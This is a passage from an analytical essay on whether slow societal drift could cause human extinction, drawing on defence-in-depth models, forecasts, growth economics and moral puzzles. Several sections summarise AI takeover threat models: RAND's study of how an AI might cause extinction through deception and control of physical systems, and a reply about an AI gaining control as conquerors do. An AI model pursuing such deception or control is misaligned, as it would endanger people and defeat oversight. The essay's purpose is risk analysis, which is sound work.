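On this reading, the decisive event is the moment the outcome becomes unavoidable, which is close to lock-in in premise 4. A slow extinction could have such a moment without anybody noticing. If a population shrank for three hundred years, for example, the catastrophe might have happened in the year it lost its last realistic chance to recover. The Convergence Analysis post likewise concludes that humanity's potential could, at least in theory, be destroyed slowly or unnoticed.

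Philosophers have not settled on a definition of existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves compares several possible definitions and notes that the concept is not completely clear and the terminology is not uniform. The choice of definition can still affect research. If researchers look mainly for events, they will describe few slow routes to extinction, so the shortage of such descriptions is weak evidence that no slow routes exist.

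### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), offer a more useful way to test premise 5. They ask why so many harmful processes pose essentially no risk of extinction, and they answer that humanity has three layers of defence:

- **Prevention** stops a catastrophe from starting. People tend to avoid activities that harm them.
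- **Response** stops a catastrophe from becoming global. Once people recognize a great harm, they may cooperate to limit it.
- **Resilience** stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Some people are isolated for months at a time or have several years of stored food, and a few survivors might be able to rebuild.

A danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers, so its probability of doing so is a product:

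p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that such a global catastrophe kills everyone. If *c* and *g* are both 10 percent and *e* is 1 percent, the probability of extinction is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Drift could plausibly get through the first two layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe "latent risks", in which many people do something harmful without knowing it, usually because the harm is indirect or delayed. People used asbestos widely before discovering that it damaged health, and burned fossil fuels on a large scale for decades before realizing that this was changing the climate. In a "commons risk", people know about the harm but fail to coordinate to stop it. Both kinds of risk fit premise 2. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also suggest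 that people may respond badly to problems that will not appear for generations.

The third layer is harder for slow change to defeat. Even if slow change made a global catastrophe certain, so that *c* and *g* were both 1, the probability of extinction would be no higher than *e*. To kill everyone directly, a catastrophe would have to be everywhere people could live, travel with them as a disease does, or involve someone deliberately trying to reach them all. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set aside the possibility of it reaching everyone by chance, because that would take extraordinary bad luck.

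They also describe two indirect routes, which fit gradual drift better. The environment could change until it no longer supported human life, or until people had too few healthy children to replace themselves. Alternatively, society could lose some ability it needed for long-term survival. One of their examples is a social structure that cannot adapt to new circumstances, which might lead to extinction over hundreds or thousands of years. They don't estimate how likely this is, but it clearly would not require anything to seek out and kill the last survivors.

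Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards can also support either side of the argument. If two independent safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time, they fail together once in 10,000 cases (0.01 × 0.01), so two fairly good safeguards provide excellent protection. But slow erosion could raise each failure rate to 10 percent without killing anyone. Each safeguard would still work nine times out of ten, yet both would fail together once in 100 cases, a hundred times as often as before.

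The safeguards could be more likely to fail together if they are not independent. For example, a loss of public trust might weaken both a government's response to a disease and people's willingness to share food afterwards. If the second safeguard failed half the time when the first had failed, both would fail in one case in 20. The formula can allow for this, because *g* and *e* are conditional on the earlier failures, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they have not considered how the layers interact. All these figures are for each serious shock, not each year, so the total risk depends on how often such shocks occur.

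### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tested how hard it would be to kill everyone. Their hypothesis was that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tried to disprove this. They counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, and they asked whether an AI could cause it, leaving aside whether it would try.

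They examined three methods, which Vermeer describes in his article and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes with quotations from the report:

- **Nuclear war:** they found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads and caused a nuclear winter.
- **Disease:** a designer could probably combine pathogens to make them almost 100 percent lethal, and an AI could spread them quickly around the world. It would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.
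- **Deliberate heating of the planet:** a few hundred megatons of gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a possible disproof of the hypothesis, though the team was unsure how AI would be instrumental in it.

In all three cases, an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, deceive or persuade people for long enough, and keep operating after the people who maintained it were gone. The team concluded that extinction was not plausible in these scenarios unless someone or something intended it, and that even then the obstacles would be large.

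The need for intent matters more to the drift argument than anything the study found about AI. In that argument nobody is trying to cause extinction, so nobody would track down the isolated communities after a pandemic or manufacture the gases in secret. But the study examined methods of attack, which naturally require an attacker, so its conclusions do not cover a worldwide fall in births or a society that slowly loses the ability to adapt. AI systems have also become much more capable since May 2025, which affects how soon an AI system might have the four capabilities but not how many people it would have to reach.

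The Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), objects that the team started from the wrong question. It argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the population. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction, if that were its goal, "by any means and over any timespan".

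This is a good objection to RAND's method, because an AI with centuries to act would not need a single weapon that reached everyone. It also gives slow change a role, much like the gradual accumulation of power that Cappelen and colleagues described. The objection still assumes an AI that wants humans gone, or at least does not care whether they survive. It also lacks a concrete strategy for the AI, as one commenter complained. The Observatory answered that once someone controls a population, killing it does not take advanced technology, as past genocides have shown.

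### Recovery and the smallest viable population

The survivors of a catastrophe could still fail to keep the species going. But in a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez thought that a collapse was very unlikely to lead directly to extinction within a few decades, even if it killed 90 percent of people. Survivors would live in many places and could use stored food and salvaged goods while they learned to produce their own.

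Luke Kemp's history of societal collapse, *Goliath's Curse* (2025), supports this optimism about past collapses but much less about future ones. Kemp argues that ordinary people were often better off after an empire fell, because they could go on farming without its taxes and rulers. He expects a modern collapse to be far worse because most people now depend on complex systems and would not know how to feed themselves without them, and because some states have nuclear weapons. These differences mainly affect how many people would die, and neither his examples nor Rodriguez's argument gives much reason to expect extinction.

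Estimates of the smallest population that could recover are rough. Vermeer says that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, but he does not explain where the number comes from. It is consistent with an old rule of thumb in conservation biology that about 50 breeding adults are enough to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term, and about 500 to preserve genetic variety in the long term. Actual populations usually have to be several times larger, because some individuals leave no offspring and others leave many. The rule concerns only genetics, and Arnscheidt and colleagues suspect that people need larger numbers than this to cooperate effectively.

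Where the survivors are matters as well as how many there are. Eight thousand people in one fertile valley would have a reasonable chance of surviving, but the same number in 400 groups of 20, spread over several continents and unable to find one another, might die out group by group. Dispersal makes it more likely that some people survive a catastrophe but can make it harder for them to recover. The RAND report, as The Sociable quotes it, warns that extinction could remain a high risk "even with a viable surviving human population", since a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster.

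### Estimates of extinction by 2100

Forecasters have estimated the risk of extinction, but their questions differ so much that the estimates are hard to compare. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) tried to persuade each other. The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, and the median expert at 6 percent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

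More recent figures do not settle the disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an average estimate of 5 percent in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives results from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports two of the older estimates.

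| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on global catastrophic risk, 2008 | Extinction | Before 2100 | 19 percent |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | About 1 in 6 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction, or a population below 5,000 | By 2100 | 1 percent (median) |
| Subject experts, 2022 | Extinction, or a population below 5,000 | By 2100 | 6 percent (median) |
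| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, caused by AI | No date given | 5 percent (median), 16.2 percent (mean) |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | By 2100 | 5 percent (mean) |

Only the 2008 survey seems to have included a question about extinction alone. Ord's one in six is his estimate for existential catastrophe, which is a broader category than extinction, although *The Economics of p(doom)* presents it as a probability of extinction. The AI researchers' mean is more than three times their median because a minority gave very high answers.

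Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a question adapted from the one put to AI researchers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, the highest being 99.99 percent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton put the chance at 10 to 20 percent, but told CNN that anyone giving such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

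None of these estimates separates slow extinction from sudden extinction. Most of Ord's total comes from AI and engineered pandemics, and most of the 2008 figure comes from emerging or future technologies. The 2100 deadline also excludes most of what the drift argument describes, since a decline that took three centuries would count as survival. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on the slow loss of human influence to AI, says that complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, either quickly or gradually. The researcher gives no separate figure for the gradual route.

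Better surveys might not help much. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that researchers studying extinction have to estimate very rare events, events with no precedent, or interactions among several risks and trends. Drift involves at least the last two, so a forecaster's estimate, whether low or high, is not strong evidence either way.

### How drift could weaken the defences

The main reply to the critics is that extinction could follow the accumulative path. Drift need not kill everyone directly if it removes the defences that a sudden event would have to overcome. In the layered model, drift raises *c*, *g* or *e* for many dangers at once.

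Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "risk factor" for a condition that makes extinction more likely without directly causing it. A regional war, for example, might never threaten the species, but it could prevent governments from cooperating against something that did. Two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone. They compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport had diverted flights to another, which became so congested that planes could not use separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and two collided on the runway.

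The history of life also offers some evidence that slow damage can make a sudden disaster deadlier. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that interactions between several stresses, some lasting thousands of years, probably made some of the major mass extinctions worse. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago hit an environment already stressed by huge volcanic eruptions in India. Unlike humans, however, the species that died out could not store food or plan for a disaster.

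The reply makes the drift argument more plausible but more modest, because some other event must still cause the extinction and must reach the isolated survivors. The reply's strength also depends on how much drift changes *e*. Weaker governments would make a pandemic harder to contain, which raises *g*, but they would make little difference to a remote community that the disease never reached.

Some slow changes also strengthen humanity's defences. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that astronomers have worked out the paths of 95 percent of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which no earlier society could have done. He also cites the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who argue that long-term growth is likely to make the world better able to pay for its own safety. Industrial growth leaves people dependent on fragile supply chains, but it also pays for telescopes, vaccines and food reserves,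 and it is unclear which effect is larger.

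## The view that dangerous trends correct themselves

Economic growth can pay for telescopes, vaccines and food reserves, but only if people choose to spend the money on them. Critics of premise 4, which holds that nothing will reverse the dangerous trends in time, think people usually make that choice.

The critics have to show that societies will keep responding to dangerous trends, often enough that the remaining risk stays small. They do not have to show that societies are wise or act early, because a response can come after a lot of avoidable damage and still come before lock-in.

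### How harm provokes a response

The process begins when a harm becomes visible, for example when doctors notice more lung disease in a smoggy city. People then have to care enough about it to give something up, and whether they do depends partly on their wealth. A poor family may put up with a smoky factory because it needs the wages. Once the family is comfortable, extra income matters less to it and clean air matters more. Some economists therefore expect pollution to rise while a country is getting rich and to fall afterwards, a pattern they call the environmental Kuznets curve. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, summarizes the idea: "Growth causes the mess, then growth pays to clean it up".

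Prices, laws and technology then change what people do. When a metal or a fuel runs short, its price rises, so buyers use less and companies look for substitutes without any political decision. Prices do not reflect harm to outsiders, such as the damage from smoke, until a law makes the polluter pay for it or stop. The law also gives companies a reason to invent cleaner methods, and as those methods get cheaper, the next law becomes easier to pass.

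Economists have extended this reasoning to dangerous technology in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), standard models predict that a society will "pivot to safety" as it grows wealthier, accepting slower growth for a better chance of survival, and the models seem to fit the data. *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that rich countries do not need perfect foresight because they can "solve problems as they happen", "assuming adequate governance". That assumption is a large part of what premise 4 disputes.

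### The ozone layer

The best historical example is the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. From the 1930s, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, and later in spray cans and foams. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, so they looked much safer than the poisonous refrigerants they replaced. Each new use looked beneficial, as premise 2 requires.

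In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Manufacturers disputed this. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, a larger loss than anyone had predicted there.

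Governments responded quickly after that. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They tightened it in 1990 and 1992. Developed countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Every UN member state has ratified the treaty.

The ozone layer has begun to recover. In 2016 a team led by the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon reported that the Antarctic ozone hole, measured each September, had shrunk by about 4 million square kilometres since 2000, although its size still varies a lot from year to year. According to the 2022 scientific assessment for the Montreal Protocol, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 92 years after the first warning.

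This is strong evidence that people can correct a global, invisible and delayed harm. But the circumstances were favourable. Fairly few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they developed substitutes at a tolerable cost. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country could not easily gain an advantage by refusing to join.

### What a small yearly risk adds up to

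One success does not refute premise 4, because a species must survive many dangers to last for thousands of years. Its chance of lasting that long depends on whether the yearly risk of extinction stays constant or falls.

If the yearly risk of extinction stays at 0.1 percent, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905, so the risk over the century is about 10 percent. Over a thousand years, the chance of survival falls to 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. The risk is then about 63 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the period grows.

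Now suppose the risk starts at 0.1 percent but falls by 1 percent of its value each year, to 0.099 percent, then 0.098 percent and so on. The yearly risks then have a finite sum:

H = 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of AI regulation, gives the standard formula for turning such a sum into a probability:

Total risk = 1 − e^(−H)

If H is 0.1, a world with this falling risk faces a total risk of about 10 percent over all time, roughly what the world with constant risk faces in one century.

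However, the risk has to fall fast enough for the sum to be finite. If it halved after 100 years, fell to a third of its original level after 200, to a quarter after 300 and so on, the sum would grow without limit and extinction would still be certain eventually.

| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1 percent | Total over 100 years | Total over 1,000 years | Total over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 percent | 63 percent | Certain |
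| Falls to a half after 100 years, a third after 200, and so on | 7 percent | 21 percent | Certain |
| Falls 0.4 percent a year | 8 percent | 22 percent | 22 percent |
| Falls 1 percent a year | 6 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |

The first-century totals are all between 6 and 10 percent, so people living through that century could not tell from their own survival which row they were in. Long survival is therefore poor evidence that risk is falling, and critics of premise 4 need some other reason to expect it to fall.

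### The growth model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer the most developed reason. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a world in which technology makes people richer and also more able to destroy themselves. Their equation for the yearly risk, with *k* in place of their symbol for the constant, is:

δ = k × A^α × x^β

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is the yearly risk that people cause an existential catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only immediate extinction or a similarly complete and permanent loss of welfare.
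- A is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume.
- x is the share of that maximum they actually consume, between 0 and 1. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending on things like pandemic detection or by banning risky products.
- α measures how fast technology raises the risk. If α is 1, doubling A doubles the risk.
- β measures how fast the risk falls when people give up consumption. If β is 2, halving x cuts the risk by three quarters.
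- k is a constant that sets the overall scale.

The model assumes that β is greater than both α and 1. If, for example, α is 1 and β is 2, and technology doubles while consumption stays the same, then x halves. The better technology doubles the risk, but the extra safety effort divides it by four, so overall the risk falls by half. If β were no greater than α, people could not reduce the risk this way, and catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell toward zero.

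How much consumption people give up for safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. At γ = 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more dollar. At 1.5, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, doubling consumption cuts that value to about 35 percent of what it was. They prove that if policy is optimal and technology grows at a steady percentage rate, humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if γ is greater than 1. Above 1, the satisfaction that consumption can bring has an upper limit. Rich people then gain little by consuming more but could still lose their whole future, so they spend a growing share of their wealth on protecting it.

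The result is an "existential risk Kuznets curve". At first people are too poor to give up anything for safety, and the risk rises with technology. Later they give up more and more for safety, and the risk falls. This holds even for a government that discounts the future at ordinary rates, so it does not require people to care much about distant generations.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a simulation that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set today's yearly risk at about 0.1 percent, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics, and let technology grow by 2 percent a year. The risk rises until about 2049 and in the long run falls by 0.4 percent a year. Consumption still grows by 0.8 percent a year in the long run, because people give up only part of what technology adds. In this simulation, humanity's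 chance of surviving forever from today is about 65 percent.

That is much better than certain extinction, but it leaves a 35 percent chance of catastrophe even with optimal policy. If self-correction looks like this, it refutes the claim that drift *will* end in extinction but barely weakens the claim that it *could*. The 35 percent is an illustration, not a forecast, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose several of the inputs to produce a clear graph.

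### Why faster growth could be safer

If a level of technology carries a yearly risk, its total risk depends on how many years people spend at that level. A level with a yearly risk of 0.2 percent adds 0.1 to the sum H if it lasts 50 years, but only 0.05 if it lasts 25. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each level. It also makes people rich enough to pay for safety sooner, and the prospect of a richer future gives them more reason to protect it now. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

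Stagnation would be the worst choice in this version of the model, because the yearly risk would never fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower for a while, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs and the dangers of biotechnology again. If such setbacks happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

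All this assumes that the danger comes from having a technology. If it comes from developing one, as when an experiment goes wrong, faster development may not reduce the risk. Ten risky experiments are as dangerous spread over five years as over twenty if the risk of each stays the same, and more dangerous if running many at once makes each one riskier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy makes it more likely that faster growth reduces this kind of risk too. However, they assume that one safety measure can cover several experiments, which is reasonable for testing wastewater for new diseases but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

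The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes more cautiously that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high", which implies that growth can sometimes be too fast. 2PM goes further, concluding from the revised paper that slowing technological progress usually makes disaster more likely. The paper supports this only when growth is below the safest rate, and neither version shows that current growth is below that rate.

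The effect of a delay also depends on how people use it. Gan models a company that could do its safety research before it builds more powerful AI systems, then follow its original schedule with a delay. In his main scenario, the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI is 75 percent at full speed and 8 percent with the delay. These numbers depend on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. But the comparison shows that a delay can reduce risk if people use it to prepare, whereas a pause with no safety work leaves them exposed for longer.

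Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a similar warning. If growth did nothing to speed up improvements in safety measures, faster growth could turn a good chance of survival into certain catastrophe. They add that if policy is far from optimal, faster growth may be less beneficial or even harmful.

The model also covers only dangers that strike suddenly, so it does not describe drift such as a slow fall in births or a gradual loss of the ability to adapt. It assumes that the government knows how large the risk is. But *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that if advanced AI systems acquire fixed values before people realize that economic growth is raising the risk, people may underestimate the danger and do nothing.

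### Thorstad's doubts and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts there is good reason to expect such a fall in risk. In *High risk, low reward*, he examines the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. He directs his argument at people who already think the risk is high. They usually blame new technologies with unprecedented destructive power, but future technologies will probably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning would suggest that the risk will rise.

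The risk would also have to fall soon. With a 20 percent risk per century, one of the figures Thorstad uses, the chance of surviving two perilous centuries is 64 percent. It drops to about 11 percent for ten centuries and about 1 in 70,000 for fifty. Thorstad argues that if the risk is high and stays high, preventing a catastrophe this century is worth less than many philosophers think, because another would probably follow. His doubts about a fall in risk apply equally to anyone who relies on self-correction.

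He considers three reasons to expect the risk to fall. One is that humanity will become wiser, which he finds too vague. He calculates, for example, that merging every country into one could make reducing the risk at most about twenty times as important to those in charge, because several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people. Another is that people will settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids, but he cites Ord's estimate that natural dangers have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, compared with 1 in 6 for all dangers combined. A settlement on Mars would protect people much less from an engineered disease that travellers could carry there.

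Thorstad takes the economic argument more seriously, and he has three main objections to it, which he aimed at a 2020 version by Aschenbrenner alone:

- In that version, consumption drives the risk, whereas the people who worry most about extinction blame technologies such as AI and synthetic biology.
- Safety technologies can be dangerous too. A system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one toward it.
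- Societies do not spend the optimal amount on safety. Each country would prefer others to pay, and politicians often look no further than the next election.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that the newer model avoids Thorstad's criticism. It largely resolves his first objection, since the level of technology now raises the risk directly. But it resolves the second only by assuming that β is greater than α, which means that safety efforts can always outpace the danger if people give up enough. Thorstad questions whether this is true of real technologies. Bans may help in some cases, because refusing to use a technology does not require inventing another one.

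The third objection remains the strongest. In the model, a government with ordinary impatience would still invest heavily in safety, which answers part of the worry about short-sightedness. But the model has a single decision-maker, while the world has nearly 200 governments. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early version of the model, a commenter argued that countries may keep buying dangerous weapons out of fear of conquest, however rich they become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite research finding that current policy is far from optimal even by ordinary economic standards.

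The trend in safety spending is more encouraging. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. That is tiny, but they think it leaves out most of the relevant effort, such as the cost of regulation. Three centuries ago, nobody was trying to prevent human extinction. According to the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, Carl Shulman goes further and thinks the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. One of his reasons is that wealth and technology will make people immune to natural disasters, but if Ord's figures are right, that would remove only a very small part of the risk.

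### Learning without a second attempt

*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a 2026 blog post, challenges self-correction more fundamentally by arguing that extinction is the default outcome for any civilization, whatever its technologies, because competition rewards things other than survival.

The post illustrates this with a monster that will wake in 200 years and destroy humanity unless people make an expensive but affordable effort to stop it. Everyone accepts the evidence, but the author still expects humanity to fail because the costs come now and the benefits come later. A leader who spends money on the monster loses ground to a rival who spends it on the army or the economy. Those who take the danger seriously gradually lose influence, so the effort weakens.

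Competition can reward preparation. Animals evolved immune systems because infections are common and usually survivable, so animals with better defences left more offspring. Similarly, companies and countries might learn to prepare for disasters that happened often and did limited damage. But a disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to learn from it, and people have little reason to maintain protection against a very rare one. Skill at handling familiar disasters also might not help with a new kind.

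The author adds that humanity has only one path through time, so it cannot average good outcomes against bad ones, and that even a small risk per century makes extinction almost certain eventually. As the table above shows, extinction becomes almost certain only if the risk stays constant or falls too slowly.

This is a good argument against relying on trial and error. Success with smog or unsafe cars is weak evidence about extinction, because millions of people survived those harms and could vote against them. But the argument is less convincing as a claim that people cannot learn in other ways. In 1974, chemists worked out the danger to the ozone layer from theory, with no earlier case to learn from, and governments later acted on measurements from Antarctica without waiting for mass deaths. One commenter on the post raised this example, describing the worldwide ban on CFCs as a coordinated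 response to a long-term problem with a fairly cheap solution.

The Montreal Protocol also dealt with the competitive problem. Its trade restrictions penalized countries that stayed outside, and from 1990 richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the switch. The monster would be harder to stop, because doing so would cost far more than replacing a refrigerant and nobody would make money from the substitute. The ozone case shows that the hypothesis is too strong as a general rule, but not that countries would cooperate when cooperating was expensive.

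The author writes that the full theory "can easily be wrong" and that frustration may have shaped it. The author also argues mathematically that a long series of extreme shocks would eventually destroy any civilization, but admits that, taken at face value, this would doom every living species too, and concludes that survival requires a strong enough corrective mechanism. The author and the optimists therefore disagree more about whether correction will be strong and early enough than about whether it is possible. In reply to the commenter, the author accepted that a more hopeful account could easily be true, but still doubted that societies would keep devoting a steady share of their resources to survival.

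### Four conditions for self-correction

The ozone case and the objections to it suggest four conditions that a trend in warfare, energy, ways of living or control systems should meet before anyone relies on it to correct itself:

1. There is an early signal. People can detect the harm and trace its cause while most of the damage is still to come. The signal also has to reflect the real size of the danger and be alarming enough to justify a costly response.
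2. The delay is short. The time people need to agree on a response, plus the time the response takes to work, is less than the time left before lock-in.
3. Some party is able to act. A government, a company or a group of them can change the trend, and can do so without losing too much to rivals.
4. The harm is reversible. It stops growing or heals once its cause stops, at a cost people will pay.

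CFCs met all four conditions, though they met the second only because their chemistry happened to be favorable. Developed countries took 22 years from the first warning to end most of their production, and CFCs stay in the air for decades. If each tonne had done several times as much damage, the same response could have come too late.

A trend that fails one of these conditions could still stop for an unrelated reason, such as an invention that makes it obsolete, so the failure does not prove premise 4. But it does mean that we cannot rely on the harm itself to end the trend. The same conditions apply to the corrections that optimists already point to, including cuts in nuclear warheads, cheap solar power and the growth of groups with high birth rates.

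## Whether steps that are each harmless can add up to a fatal result

Self-correction needs an early signal, which may be missing if each step seems to do no harm at all. Philosophers have tested whether steps can look harmless (premise 2) and still add up to serious damage (premise 3), mostly with invented cases about pain and pollution. A step can look harmless for three different reasons:

- **Imperceptible harm:** it makes things worse, but by too little for anyone to notice.
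- **A threshold:** it probably does nothing, but it does great damage if it happens to cross a certain point.
- **Private gain, shared loss:** it is good for the person who takes it but costs everyone else more in total.

A real trend can combine all three. When fishermen overfish a lake, each benefits from his own extra catch and leaves slightly fewer fish for the others, and at some point too few remain to breed. The three are still worth separating because they call for different remedies.

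### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can leave the dial where it is or get $10,000 for turning it up by one. He can never turn it back down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so every week he has the same good reason to take the money. But settings far apart feel very different. At the top of the dial he would gladly give up all $10 million to return to 0.

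His preferences are circular. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle of the self-torturer to environmental damage. Luke Elson explains the parallel in the University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), where he notes that every day people can have food, flights and air conditioning in return for a tiny increase in greenhouse gases. Andreou's main point is that this kind of damage can happen without any conflict between people. A world government with a single set of preferences could still ruin its environment one negligible step at a time. Trade penalties like those in the Montreal Protocol would not help the self-torturer, because he has no rivals.

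Elson thinks climate change is harder than the original puzzle, because some emissions are currently essential for food and medicine. Governments face the same temptation as individuals. For example, a small rise in British aviation taxes might close a regional airport and cost people their jobs, while making almost no difference to the climate.

Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point and keep to it. Elson would stop at about £50,000, though he admits that £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable. He says the same of the 2°C limit on global warming, which is somewhat arbitrary but still worth keeping to. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* argues that this sensible advice conflicts with the standard account of rational choice. That account forbids people to give up something they would prefer, all things considered, and wherever the man stops, he would prefer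 one more notch. Andreou concludes that the standard account is wrong. In her view, the man can also sort the settings into categories, such as terrible and fantastic, and rationality requires him to end up in a good category, even though this means turning down a setting he prefers.

Defenders of the standard account reply that the circle is a mistake. *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson, 2024) sets out their argument. Extra money is worth less to the man as he gets richer, so at some setting the next payment no longer makes up for the extra pain. Suppose each notch adds 1 unit of pain. The first payment is worth 1.2 units to him, and each later one is worth 0.001 units less than the one before. He does best at about setting 200, where he is 20 units better off than at the start. By about 400 he has lost all of that gain, and at 1,000 he is 300 units worse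 off than at the start. If this is right, he should refuse every payment after about the 200th, although he feels no change when he passes that point.

On the same numbers, an arbitrary target is good enough, because near the best setting one notch too many leaves him about a thousandth of a unit worse off. But because the loss is so small, the temptation to continue never goes away. Budolfson grants that even a man who knew he was at exactly the best setting might think it reasonable to take one more payment, since the loss seems insignificant and $10,000 does not.

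Budolfson also doubts that anyone could choose the best setting in advance, without having lived with the pain or the money. He advises continuing until you can tell that you have passed the best point, and then stopping. That works well for the self-torturer, who loses only about 1 of his 20 units if he goes 50 notches too far, but it would be terrible advice if setting 250 were lethal. Quinn's man can also try out any setting each week before he decides, whereas humanity can't try out a much hotter world and then come back.

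### The harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a case where the same kind of harm is spread over many people. In the "bad old days", each of a thousand torturers turned a switch a thousand times on his own victim. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer is acting just as wrongly as he used to.

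Parfit gives two possible reasons why each torturer acts wrongly. Pain might get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a tiny amount to a thousand people's suffering, and the total is as large as before. Or each torturer might act wrongly because he belongs to a group that together does great harm. Parfit believes in imperceptible harms but prefers to rely on the second reason, because fewer people would dispute it. He imagines a torturer who comes to work alone when the victims are already in pain from natural causes, and who presses the button once. Many people think this man does nothing wrong.

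If they are right, whether a step is acceptable depends on how many other people are taking it. The same habit could then be innocent in a small population and seriously wrong in a large one. Parfit thought that common-sense morality works best in small communities for much the same reason, because anyone who does a lot of harm there must noticeably harm particular people.

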